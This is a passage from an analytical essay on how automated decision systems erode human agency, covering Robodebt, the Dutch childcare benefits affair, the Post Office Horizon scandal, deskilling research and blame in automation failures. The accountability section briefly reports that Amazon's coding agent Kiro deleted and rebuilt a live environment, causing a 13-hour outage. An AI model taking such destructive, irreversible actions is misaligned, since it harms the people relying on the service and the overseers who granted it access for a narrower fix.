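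It could do this partly because the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. If the government had appealed, the case would have moved to a level where decisions were public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that not appealing shielded the responsible ministry from bad publicity. So the government lost case after case in private, and each new recipient had to make the same argument, often without a lawyer and without knowing that anyone had already won with it.

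The scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but it continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the judge's view that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court.

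Robodebt revised past decisions by reopening payments that officials had approved years before. The government had removed the six-year limit on suing recipients for old debts, so it had unlimited time to revise decisions in its own favour. Recipients, meanwhile, became less able to prove it wrong as they threw away old payslips. The commission recommended restoring the limit because benefit recipients should be on the same footing as other debtors.

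### Repaying everything in the Netherlands

A postmaster or a Robodebt recipient could at least say the figures were false. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the figures were sometimes right, and correcting the file would not have saved the family from ruin.

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the amount later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, and the benefit covered €10,000 of it. The mother owed the other €2,000 but could prove paying only €1,700. Under a proportionate rule, the benefit might cover the same five-sixths of the €11,700 actually paid, or €9,750, and she would return €250. The tax administration instead held that a parent who had not paid her full share was entitled to nothing. It would have reclaimed the whole €10,000, though nearly all of it had gone on childcare.

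In some cases the process began with a risk model that chose which applications an official should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score, and the official who received the file was not told why the model had selected it. She could ask the parents for more documents, but she could not tell whether the selection made sense. The parents could not challenge the selection because they didn't know about it. In fraud investigations, officials stopped benefits for groups of families who used the same childminding agency before establishing what each family had done.

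Under the all-or-nothing rule, an official who found a payment missing could not choose a smaller penalty. When the tax administration classed parents' conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, it also refused them a payment plan suited to their income. Parents could object and then go to court, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that the law required full repayment. A lower-court judge who sympathised with a family could expect the Council to overturn a milder ruling.

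In October 2019 the Council changed its mind and held that the tax administration could set a proportionate amount, although Parliament hadn't changed the relevant words of the law. The law had therefore given officials more freedom than they believed, but the country's highest authority on the question had told them otherwise for years, so it is hard to say that they could have used that freedom.

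In its report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a Dutch parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. One witness, a legal adviser, had warned her managers in 2017 that the administration had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but they did not follow her advice. Even an insider whose job was to say what the law required could not use individual cases to get the rule changed. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), warned that something similar could happen again.

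### What a working right to contest requires

All three groups had some formal way to object. To be useful, a right to contest a decision must include at least notice of the decision, the reasons for it, an independent review with the power to change the outcome, and a way for repeated corrections to lead to a change in the rule.

People need to receive notice while an objection can still make a difference. The Robodebt commission recommended that departments explain on their websites, in plain language, where they use automated decisions. This is worth doing, but few people read a department's website to find out whether it has made a mistake about them, so the department should also disclose the automation in the letter announcing the decision. That letter may not reach the claimant when an agency reopens a claim from five years earlier and the claimant has moved.

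The grounds given for a decision should be specific enough for the person affected to challenge. A Robodebt recipient would have learned a great deal from one sentence saying that the department had divided her annual income by 26. Where no ordinary recipient could assess the rules, the commission wanted departments to publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

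Researchers on recourse have proposed a different kind of explanation. As Ji describes it, this tells a person what would have to change for her to get a different result, for example that a loan applicant needs a higher income. Such advice is useful if the decision was right. A postmaster with an imaginary shortfall could get a different result by paying £1,000, as the Post Office told her to, but she needed a way to show that the decision was wrong.

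A review needs independent evidence as well as an independent reviewer. A second official who consults the same faulty record will reach the same conclusion, however open-minded she is. At the Post Office, auditors, managers and prosecutors could all honestly agree that money was missing because they all relied on Horizon. A useful review would have started from other evidence, such as the customers' receipts or Fujitsu's list of known errors. Where no other evidence exists, the burden of proof decides the case, so it should fall on the party that was better placed to keep the records. Computer Weekly reports that a witness similarly said postmasters with balancing problems in Horizon's early years should have had "the benefit of the doubt".

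A reviewer must also be able to change the outcome before the damage becomes permanent. For this reason, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff neither start nor continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to. Some people would dispute debts just to delay paying, but the agency can still collect from them later, whereas a family that has sold its home to pay a false debt usually can't get it back.

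Harjinder Butoy's case shows how little a late reversal may restore. In 2008 he was tried on 11 counts of stealing a total of about £206,000 from his Nottinghamshire branch. He was convicted on ten and spent about 14 months in prison. The premises where he lived and worked were sold at a substantial loss, and he went bankrupt. When the Court of Appeal quashed his convictions in 2021, he had not found a job since leaving prison. Ji argues that institutions owe such people "counterfactual reparation", meaning help to recover the alternatives that a wrong decision closed off. This might include a second chance at a licence or a post, as well as money. The idea is attractive, but some alternatives cannot be recovered, which is another reason to suspend a disputed decision early.

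Finally, an agency needs a way to learn from the decisions it reverses. In the invented agency with 200 successful appeals, each caseworker might handle four of them and see nothing unusual. If someone recorded the reason for every reversal and found that 150 involved family loans, the fault in the rule would be obvious. The agency could then search for the other people it had treated the same way, including those who never appealed.

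The Robodebt commission recommended that the department that pays benefits identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions and that frontline staff have a proper way to report problems. Publication is probably the most valuable measure, because it doesn't depend on officials wanting to know about the tribunal's rulings. Recipients, lawyers and journalists can read a published decision and ask why the agency is still doing what the tribunal rejected.

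An agency does not have to accept every ruling against it. Tribunals make mistakes, and one successful appeal may only mean that a claimant found a missing document. But if an agency thinks a tribunal has misread the law, it should appeal and get a ruling that applies to everyone.

### The defence of rigid rules

Officials given more freedom to help people, as the Dutch affair might suggest they should be, can also use it to treat people unfairly. Dutch officials had plenty of freedom when they gave women smaller student grants because women could sew. Rigid rules protect people from officials who dislike them or who favour friends, and let people know in advance what they will get. Discretion tends to help those who can write a persuasive letter or pay a lawyer to write one, and they are often not the people most in need.

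There was also real fraud. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and leave, and politicians from many parties demanded stricter enforcement. Fraudsters can try to deceive or bribe an official who has the power to make exceptions.

These are good reasons to have rules, but they don't justify the rule that the Dutch families faced. It did not even treat people equally. If two mothers each failed to prove a payment of €300, each had to repay her whole benefit, which might be €10,000 for one and €4,000 for the other. Poorer parents received a larger share of their costs, so they had to repay more for the same lapse. And a strict rule gives little protection from arbitrary treatment if officials use a risk model that penalises foreign nationality to help decide whom to check.

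A common remedy is a hardship clause, which lets an official depart from a rule when following it would be unreasonably harsh. The Dutch parliament added one to its benefits law in 2020. Such a clause could let officials go back to judging students by their cars, but legislators can limit that discretion by allowing departures only in the claimant's favour, requiring written reasons and letting someone else review them. A fraudster may still benefit, but the agency can check the reasons afterwards and see whether one official grants far more exceptions than his colleagues.

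The compensation schemes for postmasters use discretion of this kind. The inquiry recommended that claimants receive what a court would award, at the top of the appropriate range, and that decision makers be able to depart from the usual legal principles if fairness demanded it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepts this. The inquiry also recommended that, in the largest scheme, the Post Office's first offer never be lower than an independent panel advised, so officials would be able to use their judgement only to pay more.

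The same schemes show that rigid rules can help the people they apply to. A postmaster can choose a fixed sum instead of having her losses assessed, which spares her from proving them with documents she may have lost twenty years ago. But some people accepted the fixed sum when their losses were greater. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, a press release from October 2026, announces an independent review for those who think the fixed sum undervalued their claims. By the end of September the schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people. A simple rule for most claims, with an alternative for those it fits badly, seems better than making everyone prove their losses.

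A hardship clause can also fail. An official with 90 seconds per case has no time to discover hardship, and one whose manager questions every exception will learn not to grant any. Even a generous official corrects only the decision in front of her, so the rule keeps causing the same hardship for people who don't know they can ask. An agency should count how often its officials use the clause. If they almost never use it, they may be too rushed or too frightened. If they use it every day for the same reason, the agency should change the rule.

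## Dependency: when the skills and alternatives needed to take over disappear

More time per case, easier refusals and fairer appeals help only if officials can still judge a claim without the software. An official who assessed claims by hand for twenty years probably can, but a successor who has only seen flagged cases may not be able to. The office may also lack the staff and records to work without the system. Agency erosion can therefore get worse even if nobody changes the rules.

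### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at this.

One reason operators lose the skills needed to take over is lack of practice. An experienced operator can change the level of a process with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly. A beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a beginner again. Her knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades if she doesn't use it.

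The operator also loses track of what the process is doing. People who ran plants by hand would come to the control room at least 15 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. Someone who has only been monitoring doesn't have this picture and has no time to build one in an emergency.

The operator has to take over when something has already gone wrong. This calls for unusual actions, so she needs more skill than the average operator and fewer distractions. But she has less skill than average, and she must also correct her own clumsy adjustments. If a reading looks odd, she can't easily tell whether the plant is failing or she has misjudged the controls.

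Telling operators to watch more carefully won't keep them attentive. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

In 1983, many of the people monitoring machines had once done the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later operators to have. If the benefits agency's software failed in the week that a new law changed how income counts, reviewers would have to apply unfamiliar rules by a method they last used years ago or never learned.

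### Why an organisation cannot simply go back

Suppose the agency had 40 officials who assessed claims by hand when it bought the software. If 15% of them leave each year and their replacements learn only the new system, about 18 of the original officials will remain after five years. After ten years, about eight will remain, and they will not have assessed a claim by hand since the agency bought the software.

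Automation also changes the records. An official might once have written in the file that a deposit was a loan and that she had seen a letter from the claimant's sister. The software stores a risk score, a reason code and the time somebody pressed a button. Without the software, a new official could not work out from these records why the agency had paid or refused the claim.

Returning to manual assessment would be expensive even if the officials had kept all their skills. If each of the 40 officials could assess 25 claims a day, the agency could handle 1,000. Once the software lets it handle 5,000, ministers and claimants will expect that number, and doing the work by hand would take 200 officials. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes the same process among office workers using AI, in which each gain in productivity becomes the new baseline,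 deadlines shorten, and people delegate more to keep up. The article argues this without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

A manager who learns that the fraud system treats claimants unfairly is in much the same position as the reviewer. She has the formal authority to switch it off, but payments would stop if she did, and the vendor presumably knows this when it negotiates the contract renewal.

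Junior staff may also learn less from senior colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers about learning with AI. In 12 of 13 accounts, the juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which code library to choose, because AI had already told them. They still asked about business rules and overall project design. Most thought they learned more superficially this way, though people are not very good at judging how much they would otherwise have learned. With fewer questions, seniors also have fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

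### Experienced doctors on days without AI

Evidence that people lose a skill they already had is scarce, and the best-known study comes from medicine. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. After its introduction, the system was active on some days and inactive on others.

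The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years of experience on average.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without AI, so another change between autumn and winter could explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), still cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but the study could easily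 have missed a difference because they are rare.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and so looked less widely on days without it. A habit like this might disappear soon after the AI was removed.

A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations in the first phase, 26.7% in the second and 27.2% in the third. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate differed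 significantly between the first and third phases.

This doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is within the statistical uncertainty. The inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year's more practice by the third phase, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the Polish study, point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

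*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. So it is reasonable to worry about experienced doctors losing their skills, but this effect is not established.

### Programmers who never learned the skill

The evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because some of it comes from a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

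The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. They were not significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The score gap was largest on debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. People who check an AI's code especially need this skill. Programmers without AI had more practice at it because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

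How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal:

| How participants used the AI | Participants | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
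| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the people who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. The random assignment only supports the overall comparison. The experiment also lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it shows only that AI reduced what people learned from one exercise. They might still learn the material later. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

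*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a similar finding with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. This evidence is weaker because people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask for help.

Longer-term effects are hard to separate from everything else that has changed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, but acknowledges that its comparison can't show that AI is the cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored far higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams, where they couldn't. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes.

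### Accepting the answer on the screen

Some experiments cited as evidence of lost skill tested participants while the AI was still available. These experiments show that participants relied on the AI, but can't show what they could have done alone.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people tried to solve short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers made give wrong answers about half the time. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that participants consulted it more than half the time, and that those who did adopted its wrong answers in over 80% of cases. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI, disliked effortful thinking or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability.

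The 80% figure covers only people who had chosen to ask for help, and some of them presumably couldn't have solved the puzzle anyway. The others were probably as capable after the experiment as before it.

Professionals rely on AI in this way too. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI recommendations some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and judged them less accurately than those with the worse AI. This is evidence of reduced effort rather than lost ability, since the same recruiters might have done well with the worse AI.

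Spatola's research on chatbots comes closer to showing a lasting effect. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024) compared help in the form of instructions, direct answers, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that direct answers led people to rely on the chatbot more over time, and that this reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article doesn't give the size of the effect. The finding suggests that relying on a system can become a habit, which is worse than a single lapse but doesn't mean that people could no longer do the task themselves.

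An employer needs to know whether a reviewer has stopped bothering to assess claims or never learned how. A reviewer who has the skill may only need more time or a reminder of what the system gets wrong, but one who never learned it will make poor decisions however much time she has.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly than any of these studies that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and build up knowledge. Experts therefore lose their skills, and newcomers never become experts. Both also lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are least prepared for the rare cases when intervention is most needed. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents, with the added worry that companies will train agents on the approvals of worn-out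 supervisors.

Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt, and cite users' own reports of mental decline and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI.

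Agents do differ from search engines, but the evidence of decline is weak. People whose brains are less active while AI writes their essay may just be working less hard. Showing a lasting loss would require taking away the AI and testing whether the writers recover.

The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that using an explanation takes critical judgement, which they think supervision wears away. They also note that no interface can fix a supervisor's workload, which seems right whether or not supervision damages judgement.

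The third objection is that people won't need to supervise AI once developers have aligned it, meaning that it reliably does what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, that the law requires oversight now, and that training on users' preferences can't guarantee alignment because users often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less careful. These are good reasons to keep supervising AI for now, though the legal requirement is the weakest because a law can require something useless.

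Other results count against the slogan. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers supervising a coding agent fixed far more of its silent defects after they had seen what they missed, so people can also learn from supervising. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment lost confidence in their own first answers, but those answers were as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test for gradual decline, but both suggest that the damage isn't inevitable.

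There is evidence that people who hand over a task while they are still learning it tend to learn less, and that people who supervise for long stretches become less attentive. Experienced people may also lose skill, but studies of doctors have had conflicting results. To find out whether supervision itself causes this loss, researchers would need to follow people who supervise an AI for a year or more, alongside similar people who keep doing the work, and test both groups without the AI.

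### Skills that nobody needs

Losing these skills may not matter much. People have always dropped skills that machines made unnecessary, usually without becoming any less free. AI also lets people do things they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described taking on work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI, but a developer who can now build a whole application has probably gained more than she lost by forgetting some syntax.

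Even the Polish doctors' patients might be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If AI raised these doctors' original rate by that much, they would detect adenomas in 36.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 22.4% without it. Patients as a whole would then be worse off than before only if the AI was unavailable for more than about 57% of examinations. But the experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it. If that is typical, AI brings no gain to offset a loss of skill.

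Deferring to the system can also be sensible. *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's view that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", because a system that is statistically better than the person may give better results. But if every reviewer reasonably defers and none can assess a claim unaided, the agency may not notice when the software gets worse.

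Losing a skill is agency erosion only when the person's role depends on that skill. Suppose an agency uses software to process claims and decides that whenever the software fails, it will keep paying everyone until the software works again. Reviewers would not need to process claims by hand during an outage, and forgetting how would not harm claimants. But if the agency's emergency plan says that reviewers will take over, their lost skill is agency erosion, because the plan gives them a role they can't perform. The same is true if reviewers are supposed to catch the software's mistakes, since they need to know what a sound decision looks like even if they never have to take over.

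### Practice, rotation and rehearsal

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people regularly work without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They draw these measures from earlier research, but don't say how large an effect any of them has.

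The Polish study is a rough test of rotation. After AI was introduced, the doctors still did 648 of the study's 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, which is far more unaided practice than most employers would allow. Even so, their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it. In Norway, the doctors went back to working entirely without AI and showed no clear loss, so longer unaided periods might work better. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

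Feedback may matter more than the amount of practice. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day, so she can repeat the mistake for months. The benefits agency could give each reviewer ten closed cases a week to assess without the software, then show her the correct answers. It would choose cases in which a later investigation or appeal had established the truth. At 12 minutes per case, this would take two hours, or 5% of a 40-hour week. The improvement among the coding agent's supervisors makes this promising, though it is untested as a way to preserve skill over years.

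The agency would have to make sure the software was off. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Employees with a target to meet would be at least as tempted.

It is harder to decide how newcomers should learn. The programming experiment suggests having them do the work by hand first. But the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend it for trainees in particular. Trainees made to work without it could miss some patients' polyps. Practice on closed cases or simulators avoids this risk, so it makes sense to use those where possible.

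Another remedy is to use a worse AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that this may sometimes give employers the best results, because people stay alert. But a deliberately unreliable system makes more mistakes for people to catch, and Bainbridge warned that operators who see too many artificial failures will stop trusting the machine.

Organisations can also rehearse working without the system. The benefits agency might switch off its software for one day each quarter and process claims by hand. Four days a year would do little to maintain anyone's skill, but the agency would learn how many claims its staff could handle, whether they could understand the records, and who still knew the rules. It could then hire people, have reviewers record their reasons in plain words, or admit that its emergency plan would not work.

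Operators cannot rehearse for a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies, not set responses. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence the instructions lacked.

When a failure would develop within seconds, even a well-practised operator can't take over. Bainbridge thought such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that engineers shouldn't build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. For slower processes, she expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at taking over during ordinary work. A manager may struggle to get money for this training, since the system will have run for years without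 anyone needing to step in.

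## Accountability: when the person who answers is not the one who decides

When a system fails after years in which nobody had to step in, people ask who was responsible, and they usually find someone's name in the file. Suppose a newspaper finds out that the benefits agency stopped an honest claimant's payments. The reviewer approved the stop, so her manager can discipline her. If the claimant asks why it happened, the reviewer can only say that the screen showed "high risk" and that she had ninety seconds to decide. The reviewer can't repay the missing money or prevent the software from flagging the same claimant next month.

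People use "accountable" in at least three senses. It can mean being able to explain a decision, being liable to a sanction if it was wrong, or being able to correct it. A shopkeeper who overcharges a customer is accountable in all three senses, because she can explain the mistake, refund the money, and lose the customer if she refuses. Agency erosion often leaves a reviewer with only the liability. She can be sanctioned because her name is on the record, even if she doesn't know enough to explain the decision and has no power to correct it. In the Horizon affair, for example, postmasters were liable for shortfalls they could neither explain nor correct.

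### When blame lands on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure over which the operator had limited control. This can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve also opened as designed, but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Valves left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

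The operators knew from the alarms that something was wrong, but no instrument directly measured how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the pumps that were still adding it, and over a third of the core melted.

A presidential commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. This is probably true, since the operators could have left the pumps running, but they lacked the information they needed to know that they should. Elish objects that "human error" in such reports generally means the operator's error. Humans also designed a control room without the crucial gauge, and managers ignored a filter that had been clogging for weeks.

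Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot stopped working and the computer stopped protecting the plane from a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high. One pilot pulled the nose up. Lowering it, as every pilot learns to do in a stall, would have saved the plane, and Elish accepts that the crew should have had enough knowledge and time to do it.

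Several things also made the pilots' task harder. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated planes. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

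This is a weaker example of blame without control than Three Mile Island, because the pilots had working controls and made a serious mistake with them. It still supports the claim that they took more than their share of the blame. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned the sensors only later, although the French investigators had also listed problems with training and with the plane's warnings. Certification rules also shift blame to the pilot, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

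Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Its display indicated that no dose had been delivered, so technicians gave another. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. Operators are most likely to be blamed just after a dramatic accident, when people know who was at the controls but not what went wrong.

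Some newer possible cases involve AI agents. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had set Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a defect in one service. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the live environment, which took the service down for 13 hours in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because the engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. The paper relies on second-hand accounts, and Amazon has a point, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment without permission to do so. But Amazon required two people to approve such changes when engineers made them and had never extended that rule to agents, and the engineer can hardly be blamed for that.

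### Blame when both drivers make a mistake

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The driver was looking down and braked too late. The car's software had also misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

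In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to read short stories about fatal crashes. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and, in some studies, how much each had caused the death.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. In stories where the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, the human got more blame than the machine in all five studies, though the gap varied widely.

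| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with two drivers | 786 | 16.9 |
| Shared-control cars, with one-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| Stories made to look like newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| The same kind of articles, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

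The last study is the best guide to what the public thinks. Participants blamed the machine driver heavily and the human driver slightly more, with both scores in the high sixties, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that people excuse the machine.

More worryingly, participants in the first study gave machines an average blame score of 68 when machines filled both roles, but 57 for the same failure when a human was the backup. Participants rated each driver separately, so they could blame the human without blaming the machine less. A company may therefore get less blame for a faulty machine just because somebody was sitting next to it, which would give the company a reason to keep an empty role. Awad and colleagues expect similar results in medicine and the courts, but they only tested cars, and people reading about an imaginary death may judge differently from jurors.

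### When blame lands on nobody

In the opposite failure, a harmed person can find no one to blame. Writers have given this failure several names, which are easy to confuse. The claimant whose loan from her sister looked like income can illustrate the differences between them.

In a 1969 essay in The New York Review of Books, the political theorist Hannah Arendt described a fully developed bureaucracy as a government in which a citizen with a grievance has nobody left to argue with, and added that "the rule by Nobody is not no-rule". The Marginalian's *Hannah Arendt on How Bureaucracy Fuels Violence* (2013) quotes her view that this is the most tyrannical government of all, because there is "no one left who could even be asked to answer". The claimant lives under rule by nobody if every official she reaches is correctly applying a rule that none of them can change. Arendt goes too far in treating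 everyone in such a system as equally powerless. In the Dutch agencies, power had moved to the people who wrote the software, whom a citizen with a complaint would never meet.

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in 1980. As Medsker and Virmani summarise it, responsibility in a complex organisation spreads across so many people that no individual seems accountable for the result. A policy officer defined income, an analyst set the threshold, a vendor wrote the code and the reviewer clicked the button. This can happen without a machine and without anyone behaving badly. Unlike rule by nobody, it is a difficulty more for the investigator than for the citizen, and good records can reduce it. Thompson still wanted to judge officials individually for what each contributed.

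Records would not close the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted, so Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over it to be responsible. Unlike the problem of many hands, this gap could arise even if only one person built and used the machine.

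Medsker and Virmani reject the idea of a responsibility gap, since a person always chose the system's objectives and permissions. They are right that somebody can usually answer for those choices. If an agency lets an unpredictable program stop payments, its managers can't foresee which honest claimants will lose their money, but they can foresee that some will, so they can answer for that harm. Most of the supposed gap consists of cases like this. When a careful person would not have expected that kind of harm, nobody may deserve blame, though someone should still repair the damage.

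An accountability sink is an arrangement that stops complaints from having any effect. The term comes from Dan Davies, a former banking regulator who wrote *The Unaccountability Machine*. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he describes it as a mechanism that produces decisions with no identifiable human owner. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes a further condition from his book, that feedback from the person affected must not influence how the system operates.

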